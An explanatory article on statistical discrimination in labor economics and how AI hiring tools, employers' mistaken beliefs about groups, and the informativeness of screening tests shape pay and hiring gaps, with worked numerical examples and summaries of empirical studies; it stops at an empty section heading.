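# Algorithmic hiring and statistical discrimination: why employers' mistaken beliefs about groups can outlast better screening

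## Hiring when skill cannot be seen

Statistical discrimination is unequal treatment that arises when a decision-maker cannot observe a quality that matters, such as skill, and uses a person's group as a clue to it. Economists developed the idea in the 1970s, chiefly to explain why equally able workers might earn different wages in a competitive labor market. This kind of discrimination can occur without hostility towards anyone. An employer who thinks that a group contains few skilled workers will rate its members below other applicants with the same résumé and test score, whether or not the belief is true.

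Algorithmic hiring is the use of software to score, rank or filter job applicants. Its vendors offer employers more evidence about each applicant, which should make employers rely less on beliefs about the applicant's group. But some of those beliefs are false, and an employer can keep a false belief even when the scores are very accurate. Economists can use fairly simple mathematics to work out how much of the resulting inequality better screening removes.

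### What the employer knows

An employer considering a stranger wants to know how productive that person will be. Economists call this the worker's skill type, and the simplest models have only two, high and low. The employer cannot see it. What the employer does have is a signal, meaning anything observable that bears on skill (a résumé, a test result, a score from an algorithm), and a prior belief, meaning the share of each skill type that the employer thinks the applicant's group contains. Bayes's rule, the standard rule of probability for revising a belief in the light of evidence, combines the two into a posterior belief about the individual. Escudé, Onuchic and colleagues (2026), in *Misperception and Informativeness in Statistical Discrimination*, build their theory of pay on this step. With two types the rule is:

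chance that the applicant is a high type = (q × H) / (q × H + (1 − q) × L)

Here q is the share of the group that the employer believes to be high types, H is the probability that a high type produces the signal, and L is the probability that a low type does. The signal structure is the set of these probabilities for every signal and type.

Suppose a high-type worker produces $100 of value a day and a low-type worker produces nothing. Every applicant takes a test that 80% of high types and 20% of low types pass. Workers from two groups, A and B, apply, and half of each group are high types. Employers know this about group A but believe that only 30% of group B are high types.

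In this example, employers believe that 50 of every 100 applicants from group A are high types and 50 are low types. They expect 40 of the high types and 10 of the low types to pass the test, so they give an A applicant who passes an 80% chance of being a high type. For group B, they believe that 30 of every 100 applicants are high types and expect 24 of them to pass, along with 14 of the 70 low types. They therefore give a B applicant who passes a 63% chance of being a high type (24 out of 38). If firms compete for workers until pay equals the value they expect, the A applicant earns $80 a day and the B applicant $63, for the same result on the same test.

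| Daily pay | Group A (believed 50% high types) | Group B (believed 30% high types) |
|---|---|---|
| Worker who passes | $80 | $63 |
| Worker who fails | $20 | $10 |
| Group average | $50 | $36 |
| Group average if there were no test | $50 | $30 |
| Group average if the test were perfect | $50 | $50 |

In these averages, the prior belief q sets the pay for each test result, while the true share of high types, p, determines how many people get each result. Half of group B passes, exactly as in group A, so the employers' mistake costs the average B worker about $14 a day. The last two rows show the extremes that Escudé and colleagues use to introduce their argument. Without any information, everyone in a group is paid according to what employers believe about the group, and with complete information, the belief has no effect on pay.

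### Scores, noise and group averages

Real skill comes in more than two grades. The economist Edmund Phelps treated it as a continuous scale in a short 1972 article, and Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, restated the model in the form that textbooks still follow. A test score equals true skill plus random error. Skill follows a bell curve around the group's mean, and the error follows a bell curve around zero. The employer's best estimate of an applicant is then a weighted average:

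expected skill = g × signal + (1 − g) × believed group mean

g = variance of skill / (variance of skill + variance of error)

Variance is the usual statistical measure of spread. The weight g lies between 0 and 1 and rises as the signal gets less noisy. The employer relies almost entirely on the score when the test is very precise, and on the group mean when it is very poor.

Suppose the variance of skill and the variance of the test's error are both 100, so the weight g on the test score is 0.5. Employers believe average skill is 100 in one group and 90 in another. If an applicant from each group scores 110, the estimates of their skill are 0.5 × 110 + 0.5 × 100 = 105 and 0.5 × 110 + 0.5 × 90 = 100. If a better test cuts the variance of the error to 25, g rises to 0.8 and the estimates become 108 and 106. The ten-point difference in belief therefore produces a five-point gap between the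 estimates under the first test and a two-point gap under the better one. Some gap remains as long as the test makes any error.

The believed mean in this calculation need not be the true one. Aigner and Cain assumed that it was, because employers who overpaid one group relative to another would lose business to employers who judged better, so such a mistake should not last in a competitive market. In a footnote they allowed an exception for when all current and potential employers make the same error. Escudé and colleagues start from that case. In their model, firms compete for workers but share one prior belief, which may be wrong.

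Even when employers think two groups are equally skilled, they can judge applicants with equal scores differently if the test predicts skill better for one group. Escudé and colleagues give the example of the SAT, the US college-admissions test, which predicts academic ability less well for poorer students than for richer ones. If both group means are 100 and g is 0.8 for one group and 0.5 for the other, a score of 120 produces estimates of 116 and 110, and a score of 80 produces estimates of 84 and 90. High scorers from the group with the noisier test lose and low scorers from that group gain. The two effects cancel, so average pay is the same in both groups. For this reason, Aigner and Cain denied that Phelps had described economic discrimination. Onuchic (2023), in *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination*, distinguishes individual-level discrimination, in which two people with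 the same signal are judged differently, from group-level discrimination, in which two groups with the same distribution of skill receive different average wages.

A gap between groups does appear when pay or hiring is not proportional to expected skill. Aigner and Cain considered employers who dislike risk and therefore pay less for a worker whose skill they can estimate only roughly, though they thought this effect too weak to account for racial pay differences of perhaps 10 to 30 percent among workers with equal schooling. They also considered employers who hire only above a cut-off. If a firm in the last example hires anyone whose estimated skill is at least 110, applicants from the group with the more reliable test need a score of 112.5, and the others need 120. About 13% of the first group and 8% of the second are hired, although the two groups are equally skilled and the firm's beliefs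 about them are correct.

### Why the comparison holds skill equal

In 1957, the economist Gary Becker had proposed a different explanation of pay gaps. In his account, called taste-based discrimination, employers treat members of a group worse because they dislike hiring them, whatever they believe about the group's skill.

These theories need a definition of equal treatment. Aigner and Cain defined discrimination as unequal pay for equal productivity, and most later work compares groups with the same true distribution of skill. If average pay differs between two such groups, the cause must be employers' beliefs, their tastes or the signals they see. Escudé and colleagues also compare such groups, and they exclude tastes by assuming that each worker's pay equals the value employers expect from that worker.

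Aigner and Cain do not count a group's lower pay as labor-market discrimination if it results from bad schools and scarce training that left the group less skilled on average before its members looked for work. They call the source of that lower pay "premarket discrimination." A society could therefore have no pay gap between equally skilled groups and still be very unequal.

The labor market is also harder to separate from what comes before it than the method makes it look. Onuchic describes a model by Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury in which workers decide whether to invest in training that employers cannot observe directly. If employers expect few members of a group to have trained, they discount good signals from that group. Its members then gain less from training, so fewer of them train, which makes the employers' belief accurate.

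Even employers with correct beliefs about groups will give different estimates to equally skilled workers from different groups. If the groups' means really are 100 and 90 and employers use the noisy test with g at 0.5, workers whose actual skill is 110 will on average receive an estimate of 105 if they come from the first group and 100 if they come from the second. Aigner and Cain did not count this as discrimination between groups, since each group as a whole earns what it produces. Escudé and colleagues point out that their model covers it under a second interpretation, in which employers judge the whole population correctly and the researcher compares equally skilled subgroups within it.

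### AI screening tools in 2026

In the theory, an AI screening tool is a source of signals about an applicant's skill. How useful those signals are depends on what the developer trained the tool to predict. Developers cannot train it on skill itself because nobody has a record of skill.

Résumé scoring is the standard example. Brookings' *Challenges for mitigating bias in algorithmic hiring* describes a version in which a developer gives a machine-learning system the résumés of current employees and data on their work, such as sales figures. The system finds the words that successful employees tended to use, and the resulting model scores new résumés accordingly.

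Other vendors use psychometric tests or games. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained data on about 4.2 million applications made between 2018 and 2022 through one such vendor, pymetrics. Applicants played 12 or 16 short online games meant to measure traits such as processing speed, planning ability and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. The model scored each applicant between 0 and 1 and recommended those who scored above 0.5. On average, the models recommended 58% of the applicants for a position. The score therefore reflects how closely an applicant's gameplay resembles that of people who already hold the job. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of whether the recommended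 applicants would have done the work better.

AI interview tools score candidates' answers, often from a video recording. By May 2023, more than 60 of the 100 largest American companies were using algorithms from one vendor, HireVue, according to figures that Bommasani and colleagues collected. Developers of these tools must also choose an outcome to train on, such as human interviewers' ratings or later performance reviews.

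Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary of the pymetrics study from the university's AI institute, mentions that developers are now building screening products on large language models. A recruiter can give such a product a job description and a set of résumés and ask for a ranking. Developers train a language model mainly to predict the next word in large amounts of text, then adjust it towards answers that people rate highly. Unless someone trains it further on an employer's own records, its ranking isn't based on data about who succeeded in that employer's jobs.

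Each possible prediction target has its own weakness. A model trained on past hiring decisions predicts whom the firm's recruiters would have picked, so their mistaken beliefs can pass into the score. Retention, or how long people stay, is easy to measure, but people also stay in jobs they do badly. Performance ratings come closer to skill, but they are supervisors' opinions, and Brookings warns that a model can reproduce the bias in reviews by predicting them accurately. In the textbook setting, a signal depends only on the worker's skill and on chance, but a score from one of these tools may also depend on what somebody already believed about the worker's group.

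### How many employers use them

Published estimates of how many employers use AI in hiring range from about a quarter to nine in ten, mostly because the surveys measure different things. The most useful estimate comes from SHRM, the American association for HR professionals, which surveyed 1,908 of them in December 2025. In that survey, 27% reported using AI in recruiting and 39% reported using it anywhere in HR. Even the 27% figure overstates the use of AI for screening, since SHRM lists writing job advertisements and scheduling interviews among the most common uses, alongside screening and matching résumés.

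Stanford HAI reports that 90% of American employers use AI screening tools. That figure comes from *Hidden Workers*, a 2021 report from Harvard Business School and Accenture by Fuller, Raman and colleagues. According to the passage reprinted by Job Market Monitor (2022), 94% of employers used recruitment software to filter or rank candidates for middle-skill jobs, and 92% did so for high-skill ones. This can include software that uses no AI, such as a filter that rejects every applicant without a particular certificate. Using a broad measure of AI use, Bramwell (2026) reports in *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI During the Recruitment Process* that 79% of 1,000 hiring managers polled by the résumé company Resume Genius said their companies used AI somewhere in hiring, mostly for administrative and early-stage tasks.

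European figures are lower. The EU statistics agency estimates that 20% of enterprises with ten or more employees used AI for any purpose in 2025, so no more than that share could have used it in hiring (The Sofia Globe, 2025, *Eurostat: Close to 9% of businesses in Bulgaria use AI*).

The share of employers using these tools understates the share of applicants who encounter them, because large employers are more likely to use them and also receive the most applications. In the SHRM survey, 60% of the largest organizations used AI in HR, compared with 33% of small ones, and recruiting was the most common use at every size. The positions in the pymetrics data drew an average of 2,404 applications each, and Bommasani and colleagues judged that a person was unlikely to look further at an applicant the model did not recommend.

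## Mistaken beliefs about a group, and how to tell them from other sources of discrimination

A misperception occurs when employers' prior belief about the shares of skill types in a group, q, differs from the true shares, p. With only two skill types, the direction of the mistake is clear because employers either underestimate or overestimate the group's skill.

With three or more skill types, employers can exaggerate both a group's share of very weak workers and its share of very strong ones. Escudé and colleagues deal with this by using the likelihood-ratio order, which compares the true and believed distributions type by type. A group is under-perceived if the ratio of its true share to its believed share never falls as skill rises, and over-perceived if that ratio never rises.

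Suppose low-skilled workers produce nothing, medium-skilled workers produce $50 a day and high-skilled workers produce $100. The table gives the true share of workers at each skill level in a group and two mistaken beliefs employers might hold about those shares.

| | Low ($0) | Middle ($50) | High ($100) | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True shares (p) | 25% | 50% | 25% | $50.00 |
| Gloomy belief (q) | 40% | 45% | 15% | $37.50 |
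| Truth ÷ gloomy belief | 0.63 | 1.11 | 1.67 | |
| Lopsided belief (q) | 35% | 35% | 30% | $47.50 |
| Truth ÷ lopsided belief | 0.71 | 1.43 | 0.83 | |

Under the gloomy belief, the ratio rises throughout, so the group is under-perceived. The lopsided belief also underestimates the group's average, by $2.50, but the ratio rises and then falls, so the group is neither under-perceived nor over-perceived.

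The strict definition matters once employers see a signal. Suppose everyone except the low-skilled workers holds a certificate. Employers with the lopsided belief expect 30 of every 65 certificate holders to be high-skilled, and if pay equals expected value, they pay each holder $73 a day. Holders actually produce $67 on average. Three-quarters of the group hold the certificate, so average pay across the group is about $55, which is $5 more than its members produce, even though these employers underestimated the group. Employers with the gloomy belief pay each holder $62.50, and average pay across the group is $47.

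Escudé and colleagues prove that, as long as more skilled workers produce more in every job, a belief that is more favorable in the likelihood-ratio sense never lowers a group's average pay, whatever signal employers see. A group whose skills employers underestimate in this sense therefore never gains from the mistake. A belief that is not more favorable in this sense lowers the group's average pay under at least one signal.

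### Other reasons for unequal treatment

An employer who dislikes a group may discriminate against it without believing anything about its skill. Gary Becker's model calls this taste-based discrimination. The usual objection, which Onuchic credits to the economist Kenneth Arrow, is that unprejudiced employers would make more money and in time take over the market. Later models weaken the objection by making job search slow. If some employers refuse to hire a group, its members expect a longer search and accept lower offers, so even unprejudiced employers can offer them less. Proof that the group is as skilled as any other should change the mind of an employer who was merely mistaken, but not necessarily the behavior of one who dislikes the group.

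Accurate beliefs about a group can lead to the same treatment as false ones. The employers who paid $80 to an A applicant and $63 to a B applicant who passed the same test would have set the same wages whether or not group B had fewer high types. If it did have fewer, better information about the group would have had no mistaken belief to correct.

Employers with correct beliefs about both groups can still give a test too little weight. Suppose the groups' average skill differs by ten points and the test deserves a weight of 0.8. An employer who uses that weight will estimate a two-point difference in skill between applicants from different groups with equal scores. One who gives the test a weight of only 0.5 will estimate a five-point difference. Campos-Mercade and Mengel (2022), in *Non-Bayesian Statistical Discrimination*, use a model and two experiments to show that employers who neglect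 signals in this way discriminate more against disadvantaged groups than employers who apply Bayes's rule. Escudé and colleagues exclude this error from their model by assuming that employers know exactly how likely each type is to produce each signal.

Finally, a belief about a group can be true because employers hold it, an idea Arrow proposed in 1973. In Coate and Loury's model of this idea, workers decide whether to train, and a firm fills simple jobs and better-paid complex jobs. The firm loses money when it puts an unskilled worker in a complex job. Training costs vary from person to person, but their distribution is the same in every group.

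An example with invented numbers shows how this can lead to two different outcomes. Suppose the complex job pays $100 more than the simple one, and the firm offers it to anyone with at least a 50% chance of being skilled. The test is the one that 80% of skilled and 20% of unskilled workers pass. In each group, 10% of people would train for its own sake, another 40% would train for a gain of $60, and the rest find training too expensive.

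If the firm expects half of a group to train, it gives the complex job to everyone who passes, since a worker who passes has an 80% chance of being skilled. Training then raises a worker's chance of getting the job from 20% to 80%, which is worth $60, and half of the group trains. If the firm expects only 10% of a group to train, a worker who passes has a 31% chance of being skilled, and nobody gets the complex job. Only the 10% who would have trained anyway do so.

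The firm's belief is correct in both cases. Two groups that started out identical can therefore end up with different skills, and measuring skill at hiring would show that the firm's beliefs were accurate. Telling the firm the true share of skilled workers would not help the worse-off group. Onuchic notes that in this model the inequality would disappear if the firm and that group's workers could move to the better outcome together, and the other group would be no worse off. A false belief can also become true. If the firm wrongly expected only 10% of a group to have trained when half had, the next generation would have little reason to train.

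### Many causes for the same behavior

Researchers usually see only what employers do, which makes it hard to tell why they discriminate. *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* (Bohren, Haggag and colleagues, 2019) models this problem with an employer who hires applicants whose estimated skill reaches a cut-off. An employer with a taste against a group sets a higher cut-off for members of that group.

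In their main numerical case, the employer gives the score a weight of 0.8, believes that men's mean skill is 5, and hires men whose estimated skill is at least 6. Men therefore need a score of at least 6.25, while women need at least 6.75. Each row of the table describes an employer who would set these two cutoffs.

| Employer's attitude to women | Cut-off for women | Believed mean for women | Weight on women's scores |
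|---|---|---|---|
| Dislikes hiring them | 6.4 | 5 | 0.80 |
| Thinks them much less skilled | 6.0 | 3 | 0.80 |
| Some of both | 6.3 | 4.5 | 0.80 |
| Thinks their scores less reliable | 6.0 | 5 | 0.57 |

Bohren, Haggag and colleagues call all the combinations of tastes and beliefs that lead to the same treatment an isodiscrimination curve, by analogy with the indifference curves of consumer theory. If the weight on the score stays at 0.8, the curve in this example is a straight line, because lowering the believed mean for women by one point always has the same effect as raising their cut-off by 0.2.

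The best-known method for detecting discrimination is the correspondence study, in which researchers send employers fictitious applications that differ only in the applicant's name. At best, the results show which combinations of beliefs and preferences could explain an employer's responses, but not which combination the employer has.

Researchers often try to go further by comparing employers' decisions with how productive the workers turned out to be. If women's true mean is 4.5, a researcher who assumes that the employer knows this will settle on the third row of the table and report some prejudice alongside an accurate belief. But the employer may believe that the mean is 3 and have no prejudice. If the true mean were 5, the same as men's, the researcher would report pure prejudice and could be just as wrong. The researcher can also underestimate prejudice, as when women's true mean is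 4.5 but the employer thinks it is the same as men's.

Researchers can identify mistaken beliefs by asking employers what they believe about each group and comparing the answers with the truth. They can also vary how much information employers get about applicants. When the employer in the example gets two scores of the same quality instead of one, the gap between the average scores required of women and men falls from 0.5 to 0.25 if the employer thinks women are much less skilled, but only to 0.45 if the employer dislikes hiring them. This second method works only if the extra evidence is of the same kind. An employer who sees a school record and then an SAT score may think one is more reliable for men and the other for women, and then the calculation no longer works. The same problem would arise if a firm added an algorithm's score to a résumé.

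Economists had mostly overlooked the possibility of false beliefs. Bohren, Haggag and colleagues reviewed ten leading journals from 1990 to 2018 and found 105 empirical papers that tested for discrimination. Of these, 102 found it, and 49 tried to separate taste from statistical discrimination. Only 11 mentioned that beliefs might be inaccurate, and only 7 tested for it ("fewer than 7%" in the version published in 2025). The other papers may still have reached the right conclusions, but most of them could not have detected a wrong one.

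### A hiring experiment with known skill

To show how much the assumption can matter, Bohren, Haggag and colleagues ran an experiment in which they could measure all the relevant quantities. They recruited 589 people in the United States and India through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to answer 50 mathematics questions. Another 577 people acted as employers. Each saw 20 worker profiles that listed age, gender, country and filler such as favorite color and a preference for coffee or tea, but not the worker's score. The employers stated the most they would pay to hire each worker. They earned a cent for every question a hired worker had answered correctly, and the payment rules made it in their interest to state their true maximum.

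Next, the employers estimated each group's average score. The researchers then told them the true averages and asked them to price ten more workers.

| Gap between groups | Indians minus Americans | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|
| Average price offered (cents) | +2.14 | +1.05 |
| Average score employers believed | +2.72 | +1.89 |
| Actual average score | −0.65 | +3.32 |

The employers favored Indian workers, who did slightly worse than the Americans. If we assumed the employers' beliefs were accurate, we would conclude from the prices and actual scores that they were prejudiced against Americans. But their stated beliefs explain the whole price gap and a little more. On gender, the comparison with actual scores would suggest a taste against men worth 2.27 points, because men outperformed women by much more than the price gap. Using the employers' beliefs instead of actual scores reduces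 that figure to 0.84. The remainder need not reflect hostility, since some employers may prefer to pay people equally.

When employers learned the true averages, Indian workers' price advantage fell by 1.07 cents, or half. It fell by about four-fifths in an estimate that compared each employer's prices before and after and controlled for workers' other characteristics. This is also some evidence against the possibility that employers believed bad things about a group because they disliked it, since such employers would be expected to ignore the correction, yet most of the gap disappeared. Employers had also underestimated men's average lead over women, and after the correction the price gap against women widened by 0.64 cents, though that change is only marginally significant.

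This is good evidence that researchers can mistake false beliefs for taste, but a weaker measurement of either one. An individual employer's beliefs about a group were only loosely correlated (0.10 to 0.15) with what that employer offered its members. Tea drinkers also got half a cent more than coffee drinkers, so differences of that size don't mean much. The employers never met or worked with the workers, so dislike probably affected their offers less than it would in an ordinary job.

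### Votes on a mathematics website

Bohren, Imas and Rosenberg (2019), in *The Dynamics of Discrimination*, looked for false beliefs without asking anyone about them. They used Mathematics Stack Exchange, a site where people post mathematics questions and answers and other users vote on them. Votes change the poster's public reputation score, which is shown next to their name. An upvote adds 5 points for a question and 10 for an answer, and a downvote subtracts 2.

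The researchers wrote 280 new questions and posted them under male and female usernames, half from new accounts and half from accounts that research assistants had built up to at least 100 points, which put them in the top quarter of users. They then randomly reassigned the usernames on these established accounts, so a "woman's" reputation reflected the same quality of past posts as a "man's," although voters could not know this. They also posted 140 answers to other people's questions, all from new accounts. Moderators closed some posts early and a few others had errors, which left 273 questions and 135 answers.

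| Average reputation points earned | Female username | Male username |
|---|---|---|
| Question from a new account | 4.68 | 7.54 |
| Question from an established account | 7.01 | 3.85 |
| Answer from a new account | 4.60 | 3.22 |

New users with female names earned fewer points for their questions than those with male names, but among established users, those with female names earned more. The difference for answers was not statistically significant.

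Bohren, Imas and Rosenberg argue that neither taste nor accurate beliefs fit this pattern. Voters who disliked rewarding women should have marked down women's answers as well as their questions. Voters relying on beliefs about ability would treat the two differently, because it is much easier to judge whether an answer is correct than whether a question is interesting, so they would have less need to guess from the name. The difference between questions and answers therefore suggests that the discrimination came from beliefs, and the reversal suggests that those beliefs were false.

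A simplified version of their argument uses the numbers from the hiring model. Suppose a first voter gives a man and a woman the same rating, 6, while believing that mean ability is 5 for men and 3 for women. With a weight of 0.8 on what the voter saw, the man's work must have looked like 6.25 and the woman's like 6.75. A second voter with the same beliefs can work backwards from the ratings and also rates both at 6. Suppose instead that the second voter believes both means are 5 and knows that the first voter thought less of women. This voter rates the man at 6 and the woman at 0.8 × 6.75 + 0.2 × 5 = 6.4, and favors her from then on.

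Bohren, Imas and Rosenberg prove that if all voters share the same belief, and know that they do, the gap shrinks as the record grows but never reverses. A reversal can occur when voters disagree about women's ability and some of them allow for the others' bias. Some of these voters must be wrong, but the proof doesn't establish which, because the same reversal could appear whether the mistaken voters were those who thought less of women or those who thought more of them.

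Bohren, Imas and Rosenberg tested several other explanations against the site's public records, which cover about 316,000 users. Women and men were about equally likely to post again after similar ratings. This is evidence against the possibility that less able women gave up sooner than less able men, leaving a stronger group of women whom voters could favor without any mistake. A wider spread of ability among women could also produce a reversal, but the ratings of first answers showed no sign of a wider spread. Voters might also have disliked women but been ashamed to show it when an answer was plainly correct. The researchers think this unlikely because votes are anonymous and downvotes were rare.

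The economist Roland Fryer's 2007 model is a more serious rival, because it produces a reversal without any false belief. In his model, employers expect members of one group to invest less in their skills, so they hire fewer of them. Those they do hire are likely to find it easy to build skills, so employers expect them to keep improving and favor them for promotion. Onuchic notes that in both accounts the early hurdle makes survivors look exceptional. The accounts differ on why the hurdle was high. Fryer's result also requires the employer to gain much more from judging accurately than the worker gains from a good rating. That condition hardly fits an anonymous voter on a website.

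A taste that depends on status, such as a liking for women who have already succeeded in mathematics, is harder to rule out. The samples and effects are also small. Each combination of name and account type has about 70 questions, and a three-point difference is little more than half an upvote. The switch between new and established accounts is fairly clear statistically (a 6-point swing with a standard error of 1.9), and the public records show a similar pattern, though there the researchers could not hold question quality fixed. The experiment makes simple prejudice an unlikely explanation, but it does not measure what voters believed or how far those beliefs were from the truth.

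### Which people the belief is about

Whether a belief is false depends on which people it is about. Suppose a group has 1,000 members, of whom 300 are high types. The weaker members rarely apply for jobs, perhaps because the group's members expect employers to treat them harshly, so the applicants are 200 high types and 200 low types. An employer who thinks that 30% of the group are high types is right, but would be wrong to assume the same of the applicants, 50% of whom are high types. This error is called selection neglect. Bohren, Haggag and colleagues give a version of it as an example of a false belief that can arise from missing information alone, without prejudice or faulty reasoning.

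It counts as a misperception because p describes the workers whose pay is in question, here the applicants. On the 80/20 test, the applicants would earn $36 a day on average while producing $50, the same loss as if the employer had been wrong about the entire group. But the usual remedy, official statistics on the group's skills, would fail because it would only confirm the 30%.

Accurate information about top performers can also create a false belief about a group. Suppose a firm has 80 men and 20 women, and one in ten of each are star performers. Its list of stars has eight men and two women. *Base Rate Neglect as a Source of Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* reports four experiments with 9,002 participants, in which people who saw accurate information like this tended to underestimate the smaller group because they forgot that it had fewer people to begin with.

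The second hard case is the other interpretation of Escudé and colleagues' model, in which employers judge each group correctly. Suppose 50% of group A and 30% of group B are high types. A researcher might match group A with a subgroup of B in which half are also high types. On the 80/20 test, the average worker in that subgroup earns $36, against $50 in group A, the same gap as if employers had misjudged the whole of group B.

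In this reading, q is the true distribution for the whole group and p is the distribution in the subgroup the researcher chose. The employers' belief is then not mistaken, so a campaign to correct it would be pointless. Researchers who run correspondence studies make a similar choice when they decide which résumés to send. They can show that employers treat equal applications unequally without showing that employers are wrong about the people who usually apply.

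## What makes one screening tool more informative than another

An employer's belief about a group has less influence on hiring decisions when the evidence about each applicant is better. Vendors and researchers usually compare screening tools by a single number, such as the percentage of people each tool classifies correctly. Economists use a stricter comparison, which the statistician David Blackwell developed in the early 1950s. One tool is more informative than another if adding random noise to the first tool's results would reproduce the second's.

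### Turning a good test into a worse one

In the earlier examples, 80% of high types and 20% of low types passed the test, so it was right about 80% of each type. Suppose a clerk rolls a die for each result and reverses the result if the die shows a six. High types then pass with probability 5/6 × 0.8 + 1/6 × 0.2 = 0.7, and low types with probability 5/6 × 0.2 + 1/6 × 0.8 = 0.3. The clerk has reduced the test's accuracy from 80% to 70% without knowing anything about the workers.

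Escudé and colleagues write λ for the chance that such a test is right. To get from λ to a lower accuracy λ′, the clerk has to reverse this share of the results:

share reversed = (λ − λ′) / (2λ − 1)

Noise can only remove information about skill, so the clerk cannot get from 70% to 80%. The formula gives −25% as the share of results to reverse, which is impossible.

Discarding information also counts as adding noise. *Algorithm Design* (Liang, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of "ban the box" campaigns, which stopped employers from using criminal records in hiring decisions. An employer who sees both a résumé and an AI score therefore has at least as much information as one who sees only the résumé. But replacing the résumé with the score may not be an improvement, because neither is likely to be a noisy version of the other.

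### Why a more accurate tool can be worse for some employers

Suppose half of the applicants are high types, and two employers know this. Each has a demanding job in which a high type adds $100 a day. A low type in that job costs the first employer $100 a day and the second $300. Anyone who doesn't get the job adds nothing.

The table compares three tools. The third is a strict exam that no low type passes and 60% of high types fail. AUC ("area under the curve"), which researchers often report for scoring tools, is the chance that a tool scores a randomly chosen high type above a randomly chosen low type, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

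| | 80% test | 70% test | Strict exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| High types who pass | 80% | 70% | 40% |
| Low types who pass | 20% | 30% | 0% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 70% | 70% |
| AUC | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Daily gain per applicant, $100 mistakes | $30 | $20 | $20 |
| Daily gain per applicant, $300 mistakes | $10 | $0 | $20 |

The 80% test is at least as good as the 70% test for both employers. The employer with costly mistakes gains twice as much from the strict exam as from the 80% test, even though the exam has lower accuracy and AUC.

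Neither tool is a noisy version of the other. Some low types pass the 80% test and some fail it, so no relabelling of its results could produce a pass that only high types receive, as the exam does. If a clerk relabelled exam results so that 20% of low types passed, the clerk would have to pass 20% of everyone who failed, and only 52% of high types would then pass, compared with 80% on the test.

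Blackwell's theorem implies that if one screening tool is more informative than another in his sense, every employer with correct beliefs does at least as well with it, whatever the employer's jobs and costs. If the first tool is not more informative in this sense, some employer with correct beliefs does better with the second.

The curve in "area under the curve" (AUC) is the ROC curve, which plots, for every cut-off, the share of high types who score above it against the share of low types who do. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Optimal Receiver Operating Characteristic Curves* (2022) notes that, with two types, this curve is equivalent to one of the standard descriptions of a test in Blackwell's theory. If one tool's curve is never below the other's, that tool is more informative, as long as both tools rank people sensibly. If the curves cross, as they do for the 80% test and the strict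 exam, neither tool is more informative in Blackwell's sense. Analysts then tend to use AUC, as *A Distributionally Robust Area Under Curve Maximization Model* (2020) describes. But AUC averages over every cut-off, while an employer hiring a few people from thousands of applicants cares only about the strictest ones.

Another weakness of accuracy is that it depends on who applies. If only 10% of applicants are high types, a tool that rejects everyone is 90% accurate.

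Personnel psychologists usually report a validity coefficient, the correlation between test scores and a measure of later job performance. If that measure captured true skill exactly, the coefficient in Aigner and Cain's bell-curve model would be the square root of g, the weight on the score. The coefficient would be 0.71 for the noisy test, where g is 0.5, and 0.89 for the better one, where g is 0.8. In this model, a higher coefficient for the same applicants means a more informative test, because adding error to the better test produces the worse one. But the coefficient also depends on how much applicants differ in skill. If the variance of their skill fell from 100 to 25, the better test's coefficient would drop to 0.71, although its errors would be no larger.

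### When a higher score is not better news

Employers who hire from the top of a ranked list assume that a higher score is always stronger evidence of skill. Economists call this the monotone likelihood ratio condition. For any two skill types, the probability that the more skilled type gets a particular score, divided by the probability that the less skilled type gets it, must never fall as the score rises. On the 80% test this ratio is 0.25 for a fail and 4 for a pass, so the test meets the condition.

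A tool that predicts who will stay in a job might not meet the condition. Suppose a firm soon dismisses its weakest workers and loses its best ones to better offers, so that only the middling ones stay. A perfect prediction of who will stay then reveals only whether a worker is middling. Escudé and colleagues use this signal to show how the condition can fail.

Suppose 25% of applicants are low-skilled and produce nothing, 25% are middling and produce $50 a day, and 50% are high-skilled and produce $100. A screening tool expects the middling applicants to stay and the others to leave. Those it expects to stay are worth $50 a day, and those it expects to leave are worth $67 on average. Reversing the ranking wouldn't solve the problem, because the firm would then rank its weakest applicants level with its best. An employer who understood the score could still use the information in it. The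 condition that higher scores indicate higher skill also matters when employers' beliefs are wrong, since without it better information can lower the pay of a group they underestimate.

With two types, a violation shows up in the ROC curve. A tool that meets the condition has a concave curve, which never gets steeper from left to right. *An interpretable alternative to the F1 measure* (2023) explains that when the curve is concave, an employer who lowers the cut-off never raises the share of suitable people among those selected.

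### A score that works at only one firm

How informative a tool is also depends on what it is meant to predict. *Learning about Markets from Models* (Alidaee, Khanna and Koning, 2026) studies a Mexican hiring platform that predicts whether a worker will last more than 90 days. In a WhatsApp chat, applicants answer 42 questions about traits such as diligence and emotional control.

The researchers chose three large employers: a consumer-goods company (A), a coffeehouse chain (B) and a retail chain (C). They did not have the platform's own models, so they trained one for each firm on people the firm had hired before it used the tool for screening, 8,119 in all. The table shows the AUCs, which measure how well each model ranked workers at all three firms.

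| Model trained on workers at | Tested at A | Tested at B | Tested at C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 0.855 | 0.507 | 0.483 |
| Firm B | 0.485 | 0.891 | 0.473 |
| Firm C | 0.494 | 0.514 | 0.914 |

At its own firm, each model ranked someone who stayed above someone who left at least 85% of the time. At the other firms, it did no better than a coin toss, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.5. A score with that AUC can still contain information, for example if it picks out middling workers, but an employer hiring from the top of the list would gain nothing from it.

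The three models also disagreed about new applicants. Their rankings of the same 172,242 later applications were slightly negatively correlated, from −0.07 to −0.11. Limited training data alone doesn't explain this disagreement, because models trained on separate halves of one firm's records had correlations of 0.38 to 0.45.

The models' success at their own firms should be interpreted with some caution. They are random forests, which combine many decision trees and can detect complex patterns. A simpler method that gives each answer a fixed weight reached AUCs of only 0.53 to 0.58 at the same firms, so almost all of the predictive power came from combinations of answers. Alidaee and colleagues tested each model on workers it had not seen, but they chose those workers at random from each firm's records, so the results do not show how accurate the models would be for people hired a year later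 or for applicants the firm would have rejected.

Even if the results hold up, a high AUC shows only that a model predicts one outcome well at one employer. The coffeehouse model is very informative about who will still work at that chain after 90 days, but it may be uninformative about how well anyone makes coffee.

### Pay gaps when employers' beliefs are correct

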